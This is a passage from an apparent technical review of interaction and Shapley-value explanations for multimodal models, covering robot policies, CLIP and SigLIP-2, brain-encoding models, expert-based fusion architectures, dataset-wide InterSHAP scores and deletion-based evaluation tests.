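Shapley values for the blocks showed that the most important modality changed between phases in 25 of the 30 tasks. In tasks that depended on understanding a goal, for example, the instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and position readings mattered more later. Rankings based on Shapley values also predicted failures better than rankings based on immediate changes in movement, scoring 0.810 compared with 0.670 on a test that removes the top-ranked blocks first (higher is better).

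The cross-phase interaction between an earlier block and a later one is their second-order difference, averaged over sets of the other blocks. The two blocks can come from the same modality, such as the early and late wrist camera. The measure leaves out pairs within one phase, so it can't show whether the instruction and a camera image interact at the same moment.

The strongest positive interaction was between early wrist-camera input and later position readings. As a check, the researchers selected pairs in each task and measured them again in new contexts. The average interaction was +0.182 for pairs selected as positive, −0.066 for those selected as negative, and +0.006 for those selected as near zero. Individual negative pairs kept their sign less reliably. If each set gets a single run, every second-order difference is a whole number between −2 and 2. Even with a standard deviation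 of 0.5, an average over the 32 contexts used for each pair has a standard error of about 0.09.

The researchers do not present this average as an estimate of the Shapley interaction index, although the two may coincide. They sampled the contexts for the average separately from the permutations used for the Shapley values. The small number of contexts is a bigger limitation in practice, because 20 blocks allow 19 context sizes, which leaves fewer than two contexts per size.

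Another headline result follows partly from the definition of a negative interaction, which is that the later block helps more without the earlier one. Among 1,046 negatively interacting pairs, the later block raised the chance of success by 0.025 when the earlier block was intact and by 0.082 when it was replaced, about 3.3 times as much. The researchers also report that later information made up for the loss of earlier information in 81.3% of the negative pairs they tested, but they acknowledge that they define this as a negative second-order difference too.

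In 62.5% of those negative pairs, later information preserved success without bringing the robot's hand back towards its original path, so an explanation based only on the path would not have shown this compensation.

### What each masked input costs

Scoring a fixed answer takes one pass through the model because the answer's tokens are already known. Computing a similarity score requires the model to generate a new answer, and scoring a robot's behavior requires a complete new run.

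Parcalabescu and Frank report that comparing the contributions to an answer and to its explanation took about 7 minutes per example on one graphics processor, and about 25 minutes for the LLaVA-NeXT models. Cappellazzo and colleagues sampled 2,000 subsets and found that fewer subsets gave more variable results, particularly in loud noise. PixelSHAP took between 15 and 74 seconds per image, because it treats whole objects as players and needs only slightly more answers than there are objects.

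Measuring interactions between many small parts takes far more model runs. The earlier MultiSHAP example, with 59 patches and words, needed about 20,000 runs, which would take about five and a half hours with a model that writes one answer per second.

For robots, the 128 permutations in *IMPACT-VLA* require 128 × 21 = 2,688 runs for a task with 20 blocks. *IMPACT-VLA* repeats this with four replacement rules, for a total of 10,752 runs. Such a task also has 160 cross-phase pairs. With 32 contexts per pair and four runs per context, the first measurement of their interactions takes another 20,480 runs if none are reused.

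## How the explanation depends on the trained model

Post-hoc scores describe how one set of trained weights uses an input, including any mistakes. When FIxLIP linked the word "doll" to an image patch showing the printed word "dollar", it may have described CLIP accurately even though the match is wrong.

The scores also don't show what the task requires. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding*, Ying, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how much a trained model relied on audio with how much the task needed it. They used Qwen3-Omni, which takes video, audio and text, to predict the brain scans of people watching the TV series *Friends*, and scored it by the correlation between predicted and real brain activity. Removing the audio from a trained model lowered the correlation by 0.0665. A model trained without audio from the start lost only 0.0232, because it learned to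 compensate. The drop in the first model reflects its reliance on audio, and is nearly three times the loss from doing the task without audio.

### Encoders, fusion and checkpoints

An explanation depends on what the encoders represent. For example, an image encoder that discards colour can't produce an interaction between the word "white" and a white dog. The explanation also depends on how the later layers combine these representations and on which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) one explains.

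The same representations can lead to different explanations in different models. Suppose a is 1 if the photograph shows a table and b is 1 if the question mentions one, and both are 0 otherwise. One model returns 2a + 2b and another returns 4ab. Both models return 4 when a and b are 1 and 0 when a and b are 0, but the interaction is 0 in the first model and 4 in the second.

Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning*. The modalities' contributions can change during further training even if the model's representation of every subset of modalities stays the same, because the layers that turn representations into answers have changed.

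### The same test on CLIP and SigLIP-2

Baniecki and colleagues ran their pointing game, in which a caption names objects in a collage of four pictures, on several dual encoders. They used FIxLIP to explain all of them:

| Model | Image patches | 1 object named | 4 objects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, base, 32-pixel patches | 49 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SigLIP-2, base, 32-pixel patches | 64 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
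| CLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | 196 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| SigLIP, base, 16-pixel patches | 196 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP-2, base, 16-pixel patches | 196 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| SigLIP, large, 16-pixel patches | 256 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| SigLIP-2, large, 16-pixel patches | 256 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The FIxLIP paper concludes that FIxLIP can explain SigLIP-2 more faithfully than CLIP. But SigLIP-2 may be better at matching words to the right pictures, and the pointing game can't separate the model's skill from the method's accuracy.

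The inputs also differ between the models. In the first two rows, SigLIP-2 receives larger images and so has more patches. Its tokenizer splits "goldfish" and "ipod", so Baniecki and colleagues left out captions with those words for the SigLIP models, which removed two of the ten one-object captions and seven of the ten four-object captions. The gap of 0.07 for one object is also no larger than the spread of scores across inputs, which was 0.11 for CLIP and 0.07 for SigLIP-2.

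Baniecki and colleagues add that smaller models are generally easier to explain. SigLIP-2 fits this pattern when the caption names one object, with its score falling from 0.90 to 0.80 as the model grows, but the original SigLIP doesn't. For the models with 16-pixel patches, Baniecki and colleagues fitted only pairs made up of one patch and one word, so the method changed along with the model.

### What adaptation changed in a brain-encoding model

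The brain-encoding study is a cleaner comparison because the architecture stays the same. Ying and colleagues compared the frozen Qwen3-Omni with a version adapted to brain data by training a small set of added weights. In both versions, a trained readout turns the model's hidden states into predictions for 1,000 brain regions. They computed exact Shapley values by running all eight subsets of video, audio and transcript, replacing missing content with average embeddings.

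Each modality's map of contributions across the brain correlated at 0.963 to 0.990 between the frozen and adapted models, compared with 0.996 to 1.000 between two adapted models trained with different random seeds. The frozen and adapted models had the same dominant modality in only 74.4% of regions, compared with 97.2% for the two seeds. All the changes were towards audio, whose average contribution rose by 39% while the text's fell by 17%. Correlations can stay high despite such a shift because scaling a whole map up or down doesn't affect them.

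In this case, the choice of model mattered more than the removal rule. Replacing missing content with material from another episode instead of an average left the dominant modality unchanged in 98.2% of regions.

Adaptation also raised cross-modal mixing, the share of the prediction that reached the readout through another modality's positions, from 8.9% to 15.3%. Mixing occurs because information moves between positions before the readout takes separate hidden states from the video, audio and text positions. With a different readout, mixing rose from 11.9% to 15.8%, and the dominant modality changed in only 8.0% of regions instead of 25.6%. The layers after the backbone can therefore change the explanation even when the backbone is frozen.

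Mixing differs from cross-modal interaction defined as a second-order difference. A network that copied information from the video to an audio position and then only added it to the output would mix the modalities, but the interaction would be zero.

### Contribution drift in models that keep learning

Further training can change how a model handles inputs it has already learned. Zhang and colleagues trained models on a sequence of tasks and tracked how the models used each modality on inputs from earlier tasks. Their value function is the log-odds of the correct class against a fixed set of other classes. With audio and video, each input has a profile of three numbers: the separate effect of the audio, the separate effect of the video, and their second-order difference.

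Let c be the profile just after the model learned the task and c′ the profile later on, and let m and m′ be the sums of their absolute values. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the drift for one input is

|m′ − m| + min(m, m′) × Σᵢ |c′ᵢ/m′ − cᵢ/m|

Suppose the profile changes from (2, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 2). Both add up to 4, so the full input still raises the log-odds by 4, but the shares change from 50%, 25% and 25% to 25%, 25% and 50%. The total change in shares is 0.5, so the drift is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the output with no input is also unchanged, the prediction stays the same even though its explanation has changed.

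On AVE, a dataset of videos with sound, average drift was 0.813 with plain fine-tuning and 0.779 with iCaRL, a method that reduces forgetting by replaying stored examples. Adding either of two techniques that stabilize representations reduced representation drift by 59% to 70%, but reduced contribution drift by only 20% with one technique and 10% with the other. The two kinds of drift have different scales, so the percentages are only roughly comparable, but the result fits the proof that stable representations don't guarantee stable contributions.

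Penalising contribution drift directly during training halved it, to 0.389, and raised iCaRL's average accuracy from 64.2% to 71.9%. However, low drift shows only that the model still uses its inputs much as it did before, so it may still rely on shortcuts it had learned. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty may block changes that would have helped on old tasks.

### Experts with assigned roles

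Some researchers build the types of interaction into the model instead of measuring them afterwards. As one reason to do so, the survey *Dependency, Compression, and Synergy* (2026) describes a sarcasm detector with a single fusion model that scored roughly 89% F1 when the modalities were redundant, but only 24% when the sarcasm came from their combination.

*I2MoE* (Xin, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses four fusion models, called experts, for two modalities. Each expert receives both embeddings and makes its own prediction. A small extra network gives each expert a weight for the current input, and the final output is the weighted sum of their predictions.

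During training, they also replace one embedding at a time with a random vector. A penalty called the interaction loss encourages each expert's output to respond in a set way:

| Expert | When the image is replaced | When the text is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Image uniqueness | Change | Stay the same |
| Text uniqueness | Stay the same | Change |
| Synergy | Change | Change |
| Redundancy | Stay the same | Stay the same |

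For one film that the model correctly labelled as animation, the image and redundancy experts gave positive scores and the synergy expert gave a negative one. An expert's contribution is its weight times its score, so a large weight alone does not show how much the expert contributed. Yet *I2MoE* uses only the weights in its summaries of whole datasets.

An expert can also meet its training target without learning the type of interaction the target is named for. An expert that only added an image score to a text score would satisfy the synergy target, because its output would change whenever either input was replaced, even though the inputs would not interact. An expert that always gave the same output would satisfy the redundancy target. *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) adds that these losses do not explicitly force the experts'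 internal representations to differ.

Removing the interaction loss lowered accuracy on an Alzheimer's dataset from 65.1% to 58.7%. On ENRICO, a dataset of app screens, accuracy fell only from 48.2% to 47.6%, which is less than the variation between training runs. The loss can therefore improve predictions, but these results don't show that the synergy expert has learned synergy.

### From experts to pairs of patches and words

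I2MoE works with one vector per modality, so it can't show which image patch interacted with which word. FL-I2MoE, by Kim and colleagues, keeps a vector for every patch and token. For film posters and plot summaries, these vectors come from CLIP and the language model RoBERTa. Both encoders are frozen, so training changes only the layers after them.

The experts are still neural networks, so Kim and colleagues have to explain them post hoc. For the synergy expert, they average second-order differences over random contexts. For the redundancy expert, they introduce a score called the redundancy gap. Let gᵤ, gᵥ and gᵤᵥ be the increases in the expert's output when one adds patch u, word v or both to a context, and let gₘₐₓ be the larger of gᵤ and gᵥ. For each context,

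base = max(0, min(gᵤᵥ, gₘₐₓ))

span = |gᵤᵥ − gₘₐₓ|

The redundancy gap is the average base divided by 1 plus the average span. It is high when one part alone raises the output about as much as both together. These invented examples use a single context:

| Patch alone | Word alone | Both | Second-order difference | Redundancy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
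| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The first two rows both have a second-order difference of −2, but the redundancy gap distinguishes overlapping evidence (first row) from a word that cancels the patch's effect (second row).

The last row shows a flaw, because the pair gets the highest score even though the word has no effect. Kim and colleagues say that either part alone should nearly suffice, but their formula applies this test only to the stronger part. Using the smaller of gᵤ and gᵥ in the base would reduce this pair's score to zero.

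To test the scores, they took the 10% of patches and tokens that mattered most to each expert and formed pairs across the two modalities. They then masked 5% of these pairs, chosen either at random or by score. The table gives micro-F1 for MM-IMDb and accuracy for the other datasets, in percent:

| | No masking | Synergy expert: random pairs | Synergy expert: top pairs | Redundancy expert: random pairs | Redundancy expert: top pairs |
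|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb (film genres) | 67.89 | 57.03 | 56.00 | 61.36 | 59.32 |
| ENRICO (app screens) | 54.79 | 51.37 | 47.95 | 52.40 | 51.71 |
| MMHS150K (hate speech) | 70.04 | 67.96 | 67.98 | 68.39 | 67.45 |

Masking the top pairs did more damage than masking random ones in five of the six comparisons, although Kim and colleagues write that it does so consistently. The exception was MMHS150K, where masking the top synergy pairs did very slightly less damage. Some of the other differences are tiny. The ENRICO accuracies are consistent with a test set of 292 screens, which would make the difference for the redundancy expert two screens. The scores also come from one checkpoint per dataset and only four random contexts per pair.

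Masking a pair removes each part's own effect as well as their interaction. Masking the top pairs may therefore do more damage partly because they contain more important patches and words. This is plausible because Kim and colleagues found higher pair scores among more important parts. A more direct test would compare the damage from masking both parts with the sum of the damage from masking each one alone.

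### Where the higher F1 comes from

On MM-IMDb, FL-I2MoE reached a micro-F1 of 67.85, compared with 60.33 for the original I2MoE. Both models have the same expert roles and training loss, so the presence of experts can't explain this gain. Kim and colleagues say that the comparison uses identical backbones, but when describing the setup they say that the original I2MoE kept its own encoders, which produce one vector per modality. The gain could come from better encoders, from keeping separate patches and tokens, or from both.

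Xin and colleagues provide a better estimate of what the experts add because they compared models with the same encoders. On the same film data, adding experts to a standard multimodal transformer raised micro-F1 by 1.32 points, from 59.68 to 61.00, compared with a gain of 7.52 points for FL-I2MoE. Giving the original I2MoE the averaged CLIP and RoBERTa vectors could separate the remaining causes. Kim and colleagues also trained an ordinary transformer on the same vectors as FL-I2MoE, but their F1 table includes only the two models with experts.

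### Built-in or post-hoc explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, because the explanation is then part of the prediction instead of an approximation of it. I2MoE follows this principle at the level of its experts, whose weighted predictions add up exactly to the output. A single run with no masked inputs produces these predictions.

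*CERD* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to diagnosis when some of a patient's data are missing. Its model has one prediction branch for each modality, one for each pair and one for all the modalities together. The final probability is a weighted sum of the branches' predictions. The model divides each branch's share of that sum equally among the modalities the branch uses, so the modalities' contributions add up exactly to the probability of the predicted class.

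An exact sum can still give credit to the wrong modality. In CERD, the modalities exchange information before they reach the branches, so the branch for brain scans may also carry genetic information. Ying and colleagues measured the same kind of mixing in Qwen3-Omni. The equal division is also a convention, like splitting an interaction in half in a Shapley value.

Wan and colleagues compared CERD's contributions with Shapley values from two other classifiers that they trained on the same data. In all three models, brain scans contributed most to predictions of Alzheimer's disease, and behaviour and environment contributed most to predictions of ADHD severity, although the percentages differed. This agreement suggests that these modalities are informative for diagnosis, but Shapley values from the other two models can't show whether CERD's contributions correctly explain its own predictions.

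Kim and colleagues argue that experts also make explanations more faithful. When they masked the most important patches and words, FL-I2MoE's performance fell further than that of the ordinary transformer with the same encoders. However, FL-I2MoE may simply depend on fewer parts of the input, which could cause the larger drop even if its explanations were no more faithful.

The main objection to built-in explanation is that it explains a new model. A hospital that wants to know why its current system flagged a scan can't find out by training I2MoE on the same data. The new model may not make the same predictions. On MIMIC-IV, a dataset of hospital records, adding I2MoE to one existing fusion method lowered accuracy from 72.5% to 60.7%, which Xin and colleagues attribute to class imbalance. Even if the two models gave the same answers, they could reach them in different ways, as GridVQA-X's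 paired models do. Built-in explanation is therefore an option for people still choosing a model, while a system already in use needs a post-hoc method.

### Controls for the choice of model

The simplest control is to explain the same checkpoint several times with new random masks. Any differences between the explanations come from estimation error, because the model has not changed.

Retraining the model with different random seeds measures how much the explanation varies between trained models. If the explanations differ by more than the estimation error, the models probably use the input differently, and each explanation may be right about its own model. Claims about an architecture or about the effects of fine-tuning need this control. Without their comparison of two seeds, Ying and colleagues could easily have taken a correlation of 0.963 to mean that adaptation had changed nothing.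 More seeds would be better, because two give only a rough idea of the normal variation.

Explaining predictions from several checkpoints also helps support claims about a type of model. For a system in use, the relevant checkpoint is the one that made the prediction, and an explanation made before the model was updated may no longer apply.

Another control replaces the trained weights with random ones and repeats the explanation. Wan and colleagues cite earlier tests in which some attribution methods gave largely the same results after this change, so those results depended little on what the model had learned. The scores should change, but they don't have to fall to zero, because a random network can still have interactions. In a fusion model, one could randomise the encoders and the fusion layers separately to see which of them affect a grid of patches and words. A method can pass this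 test and still be inaccurate, because the test only checks that its results change with the weights.

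## From single inputs to a dataset-wide score

Researchers usually compare models by dataset-wide scores, which combine the explanations of many single inputs. Even if each explanation is exact, the score depends on whether researchers average the values before or after taking absolute values.

### Averaging signed or absolute values

InterSHAP has a local and a global version. The local score is the interaction's share of one input's absolute effects, and one can average these shares over a dataset. Global InterSHAP works in a different order:

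1. Average each cell of the interaction matrix over all N inputs, keeping the plus and minus signs.
2. Take the absolute value of each average.
3. Divide the sum of the off-diagonal cells by the sum of all the cells.

If φᵢⱼ(a) is the cell for modalities i and j on input a, then

Φᵢⱼ = | (1/N) Σₐ φᵢⱼ(a) |

global score = Σ_{i≠j} Φᵢⱼ / Σ_{i,j} Φᵢⱼ

Suppose a dataset has two inputs. On both, the image and the text each have a separate effect of 0.1, but the interaction is +0.4 on the first input and −0.4 on the second. Each local score is 0.4 / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 66.7%. The average interaction is zero, so the global score is 0%.

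Wenderoth and colleagues allow this cancellation on purpose, because they want a robust measure that opposing effects do not inflate. The cancellation helps when the values contain errors. If the model in the example were additive, but masking errors shifted the interaction by +0.02 on one input and −0.02 on the other, the average local score would be 0.02 / 0.22 = 9.1%, while the global score would correctly be 0%.

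But averaging also cancels real interactions of opposite sign. In a sentiment model, for example, a cheerful voice might make a compliment more positive but make a complaint sound sarcastic and therefore more negative. The model could combine voice and words on every clip and still have a global score near zero.

Cancellation can also raise the score, as the second row of this table shows. Each bracket gives the two separate effects and then the interaction:

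| First input | Second input | Average local score | Ratio of average absolute values | Global InterSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1, +0.4) | (0.1, 0.1, −0.4) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0% |
| (0.1, −0.1, +0.4) | (−0.1, 0.1, +0.4) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100% |
| (0, 0, +0.02) | (0.4, 0.4, +0.2) | 60% | 21.6% | 21.6% |

Nothing cancels in the last row. The scores differ because the average local score is a mean of ratios, which counts every input equally. The first input contributes 100% although its output hardly changed, and the second contributes 20%. A ratio of means gives more weight to inputs with larger effects. The mean of ratios describes a typical input, but it is unstable when many inputs have tiny effects, because a small error can then greatly change a percentage.

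### The explained class determines the signs

In a two-class problem the probabilities add up to 1, so an interaction of +0.4 for one class is −0.4 for the other. The global score therefore depends on which class is explained for each input. Wenderoth and colleagues' formulas don't specify this class, but a figure caption refers to the one with the highest probability.

Their results on XOR data fit the choice to explain the predicted class. For that class, a perfect XOR classifier that returns 0.5 whenever an input is missing has an interaction of 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +0.5 on every sample, so the global score is 100%. If one always explained the class "different", the interaction would be +0.5 on half of the samples and −0.5 on the other half, which cancel out. The separate effects are also zero, so the score would be an undefined 0/0, even though the model relies entirely on combining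 its inputs.

In the published breakdown for the synergy data, the average probability rises from 0.5 to 0.956. The interaction contributes 0.45 and the separate effects contribute 0.01. The interaction's share is 0.45 / 0.46, or 98%, which matches the published global score.

For a classifier, global InterSHAP mostly measures how consistently interactions either support or oppose the predicted class. A regression model has no predicted class to align the signs, so its interactions are more likely to cancel out.

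### Global and local scores of trained networks

These are the scores of Wenderoth and colleagues' networks on the artificial data with two modalities, including random data with no information about the label:

| | Uniqueness | Synergy | Redundancy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global InterSHAP | 0.2% | 98.0% | 38.6% | 57.8% |
| Average local score | 3.4% | 85.8% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| Spread of local scores (points) | 5.2 | 12.1 | 25.0 | 13.3 |

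On the synergy and random data, the global score is higher than the average local score, so opposing interactions cannot be the main cause of the gap.

They attribute the smaller gaps with the fixed XOR function to masking error. This explanation is convincing for the uniqueness data, where the interaction should be zero on every sample, so any other local value must be an error. Even there, the errors cancel only if the formula averages the local values before taking absolute values.

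For the trained networks, they attribute the larger spread to the network itself rather than to masking. The formulas alone could explain why the global score is higher than the local average. If interactions nearly always support the predicted class while small separate effects vary in sign, the separate effects cancel and the global score rises above the local average. Repeating the explanations with new replacement inputs would help distinguish the effects of masking from those of the network. Values that change between repeats contain masking error, while stable differences between samples are more likely to come from the model.

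On the redundancy data, the two summaries nearly agree, but a spread of 25 points means that many samples are far from both. If the four values v(nothing), v(image), v(text) and v(both) were just noise, drawn independently from one normal distribution, the average local score would be roughly 40%. The 40.0% on random data is therefore weak evidence that the network combined its inputs systematically.

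### Small groups in a large dataset

A low global score can hide a group of inputs that depends heavily on interactions. Wenderoth and colleagues trained a network to identify four types of blood-forming cell from RNA and protein measurements, and its global score was 1.9%. These are the average contributions to the predicted class's probability:

| Predicted cell type | Share of all cells | Interaction | All effects | Interaction's share |
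|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erythrocyte progenitor | 49.8% | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0% |
| Neutrophil progenitor | 43.8% | 0.01 | 0.55 | 2% |
| Monocyte progenitor | 5.1% | 0.12 | 0.94 | 13% |
| B-lymphocyte progenitor | 1.4% | 0.45 | 0.52 | 87% |

They conclude that predictions for both small classes depend largely on interactions. The figures support this for B-lymphocyte progenitors, but RNA alone contributed 0.60 to the monocyte predictions. The B-lymphocyte result is also uncertain, since a test set of 1,070 cells would contain only about 15 of these progenitors.

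### MultiSHAP's two dataset scores

MultiSHAP's R is the positive share of the interactions in one input's grid of patches and words. Wang and Wang summarise it over a dataset in two ways, as the average of R and as the share of inputs with R above 0.5. For CLIP, the two summaries rank the caption datasets in opposite orders:

| | Average R | Inputs with R above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO | 55.8% ± 2.2 | 50.8% ± 9.9 |
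| Flickr30K | 53.7% ± 1.3 | 56.3% ± 1.3 |

This can happen when a few inputs have very high values. If three inputs have R values of 0.90, 0.49 and 0.49, the average is 0.63 but only one is above 0.5. If all three have an R of 0.55, the average is lower but all of them are above 0.5.

Wang and Wang attribute the result to caption style. They say MSCOCO's literal captions encourage strong positive interactions, while Flickr30K's more complex captions require the model to suppress false matches more often. But more frequent suppression should lower the share of inputs with R above 0.5, and Flickr30K has the higher share.

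The difference may not be real, because neither gap is larger than MSCOCO's spread over three random seeds. With 500 inputs per seed, the random choice of inputs should make the second score vary by only about 2.2 points, so its spread of 9.9 suggests that something else changed between the seeds.

Wang and Wang also compared patients with three rare diseases. Average R was 61.3% for the disease with the most distinctive facial features, 54.3% for the one with the least distinctive, and in between for the third. They conclude that image-text interactions contribute more when the face is more informative. However, R is only the positive share of the interactions, so it doesn't measure how much they contribute. The share of patients with R above 0.5 fell from 57.0% to 53.3%, but this difference is smaller than its standard error of about 4.6 points, given 447 and 160 patients in these groups.

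### Accuracy, leftovers and information

EMAP's usual dataset score is the fall in accuracy or F1 when the closest additive model replaces the original. This score can be close to zero even when interactions are large. On the random data, F1 fell by only 0.6 points, although the global InterSHAP score was 57.8%. The network was already doing no better than chance, so removing its interactions could hardly lower its F1.

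The fall in accuracy is also a net result, so it is zero if the additive model corrects ten of the original model's errors and introduces ten new ones. Interactions can even reduce performance. In a model that predicts death from hospital records, they made up 11.0% of the global score, but the additive version's F1 was 0.8 points higher.

An average of EMAP's leftovers doesn't depend on accuracy, but the signed average over all pairings of texts and images is always zero. In the earlier example with three texts and three images, the leftovers for the real pairs were −0.5, +0.9 and +0.2. Their signed average is 0.2, and the average of their absolute values is 0.53. The leftovers for the six mismatched pairs sum to −0.6, which brings the signed total for all nine pairs to zero.

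Squaring the leftovers prevents this cancellation. It also allows the variance of the nine logits to be divided exactly into parts from the text scores (56%), the image scores (10%) and the leftovers (34%). These shares describe the model on all nine pairings, including the mismatched ones.

The pointwise information used by LSMI is different because its signed average is the quantity of interest. Suppose a label is a fair coin toss and a modality indicates it correctly 90% of the time. A correct reading provides ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats and a wrong one ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.609. The average, 0.9 × 0.588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = 0.368, is the mutual information between the modality and the label. Taking absolute values first would give 0.690, nearly as much as for a modality that is never wrong. With a trained classifier, the result is exact only if the classifier's probabilities are correct.

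### Subtitles that seem useless on average

Bai and colleagues publish the median and the share of positive values along with each average for Lluna, and the numbers often disagree:

| | Mean (nats) | Median (nats) | Positive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldSense: subtitles | −0.007 | +0.035 | 53.6% |
| WorldSense: subtitles and audio | +0.029 | +0.003 | 52.3% |
| ADNI: clinical data and MRI | −0.002 | −0.206 | 38.0% |
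| CirCor: aortic and pulmonary recordings | +0.235 | −0.113 | 44.3% |

The first row gives a Shapley value and the others give interactions. WorldSense is a set of questions about videos, ADNI concerns the onset of dementia, and CirCor contains heart sounds recorded in different places on the chest.

The subtitles made the largest contribution of the three modalities on 53.1% of the WorldSense questions, although their mean Shapley value was −0.007. The mean alone is therefore a poor reason to remove them from the model. Their interactions with the other two modalities each averaged +0.029. A Shapley value includes half of each interaction, so the subtitles' average main effect was −0.007 − 0.0145 − 0.0145 = −0.036, which the interactions mostly offset. But the interactions are weak evidence that subtitles usually help in combination with another modality, because their medians are close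 to zero and only just over half of them are positive.

The other datasets show larger disagreements. The average interaction between clinical data and MRI scans is close to zero, but the median is clearly negative, and the interaction is not positive for 62% of patients. For the two heart recordings, the average is positive although most individual values are not.

A likely cause is that the value function here, the log-probability of the correct answer, has no lower limit. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.001 when it has only one of two modalities, that term alone adds 6.9 nats to the interaction. A few confident mistakes like this can outweigh many ordinary inputs, particularly in test sets as small as ADNI's 50 patients and CirCor's 88 visits.

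### Interaction scores as evidence for a training method

Some researchers now use InterSHAP to argue that a new training method makes models combine their modalities more. Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *MSCR*, add two objectives to an existing method. One discourages the model from relying too heavily on a single modality, which they measure by how much the prediction changes when they shuffle that modality between samples. The other rewards the model when its joint prediction beats the average of its single-modality predictions. These are their global InterSHAP scores:

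| | Existing method | With the new objectives |
|---|---|---|
| CREMA-D (spoken emotions) | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| AVE (events in videos) | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| UCF101 (actions in videos) | 12.1% | 18.2% |

Accuracy also rose by 1.3 to 1.9 points. But the global score can rise without the interactions getting larger. In the first two-input example, changing the second interaction from −0.4 to +0.4 would raise the global score from 0% to 66.7% without changing the size of either interaction. The score can also rise because the separate effects shrink. If the interaction stays at 0.05 while the separate effects fall from 0.2 to 0.1 each, its share rises from 11% to 20%. The first new objective could easily shrink the separate effects, because it penalises reliance on individual modalities.

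The default model's architecture raises a more serious doubt, because it makes the logits additive. Each encoder receives one modality, and the final layer adds a linear function of one encoder's features to a linear function of the other's, so no training method can create an interaction in the logits. The scores in the table appear to come from this model. If they do, the interaction they measure arises when the model converts logits to probabilities.

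Stronger evidence from each modality separately is enough to raise such a score. In a two-class model whose logit is 0 with no input, the interaction's share, measured in probabilities, is 15% if each modality adds 1 to the logit and 27% if each adds 2. The interaction measured in logits is zero in both cases.

Chen and colleagues also measured how often the joint prediction was right when every single-modality prediction was wrong. This rate increased in every setting, for example from 5.9% to 10.0% on CREMA-D with the stronger of two sets of encoders. But an additive model can also be right on such inputs. Suppose the video gives classes A, B and C logits of 3, 2.9 and 0, and the audio gives them 0, 2.9 and 3. Class A has the highest logit for the video alone and class C for the audio alone, but class B has the highest when the logits are added.

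When they replaced the linear layer with a Transformer, which can produce interactions in the logits, the rate on CREMA-D rose from 11.8% to 25.7%. InterSHAP scores for that version would be much better evidence of learned interactions, but they did not report any.

Wen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a stronger comparison in *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning*. They trained the same model with and without an objective meant to capture synergy, using 15 random seeds. With the objective, the InterSHAP score rose from 5.8% to 7.3% on UR-FUNNY (p = 0.018) and from 1.3% to 2.5% on the MIMIC hospital records (p = 0.003). Their model mixes the modalities in a Transformer before classification, so the modalities can interact in its logits.

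They make no such claim for two smaller datasets, with 686 and 138 test samples, because the scores varied too much. They do not say whether they used global or averaged local scores, so the increase could reflect stronger interactions or, if the scores are global, more consistent signs. The increase also does not show that the model learned more synergy in the information-theoretic sense, because InterSHAP never uses the correct label.

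### What to report

To interpret a dataset-wide score, readers need its formula, including whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging, and the output and class it explains. It also helps to report the average sizes of the interactions and of the modalities' separate effects in their original units, because a percentage alone doesn't show which of them changed.

The average should be reported with the signed values for single inputs, ideally as a histogram. In the example with interactions of +0.4 and −0.4, a histogram would show that the zero average describes neither input. If there is no room for a histogram, the median, quartiles and share of positive values reveal most of the same problems.

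Reporting results separately for each predicted class, and for correct and incorrect predictions, can reveal groups like the B-lymphocyte progenitors, as long as each result includes the number of inputs it is based on. Resampling the test inputs shows how much the score depends on which examples are in the dataset.

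## Testing whether the attributions are right

When a model is trained on real photographs and questions, nobody knows exactly how it reached its output, so researchers have no known correct explanation to compare others with. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for multimodal models, found that very few studies applied more than one objective test and that none specifically measured whether explanations captured interactions between modalities.

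### What counts as the right answer

A trained model can miss interactions that exist in its task or learn ones that don't. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) therefore runs every artificial test twice. The first run explains the true function that produced the data, so any error comes from the explanation method. The second explains a model trained on that data, so errors can also come from the model, including from interactions it learned by mistake.

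Neither version is available with real data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) calls ground truth on such data "fundamentally ill-defined", because the right explanation depends on the trained network as well as the image.

Agreement with human annotations doesn't show that an attribution is right. In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about short documents, and it reached 65.7% accuracy. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave its original answer 64.0% of the time, and in most of those cases its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of many of these predictions would give it little weight.

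### Why masking tests favour similar methods

The usual substitute is a deletion test, which removes the parts an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the output falls. Ju and colleagues point out that this test is itself an attribution method. If it deletes one word at a time, it is the same as leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of deleting it. The test therefore measures how well two attribution methods agree.

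They demonstrated the problem with three methods that explain a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out deletes words, Marg replaces them with likely alternatives, and HEDGE replaces them with padding tokens. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Test deletes words | Test replaces words | Test pads words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
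| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method outperforms the others on the test that resembles it. The last column is on a different scale because that test pads the words a method ranks as unimportant.

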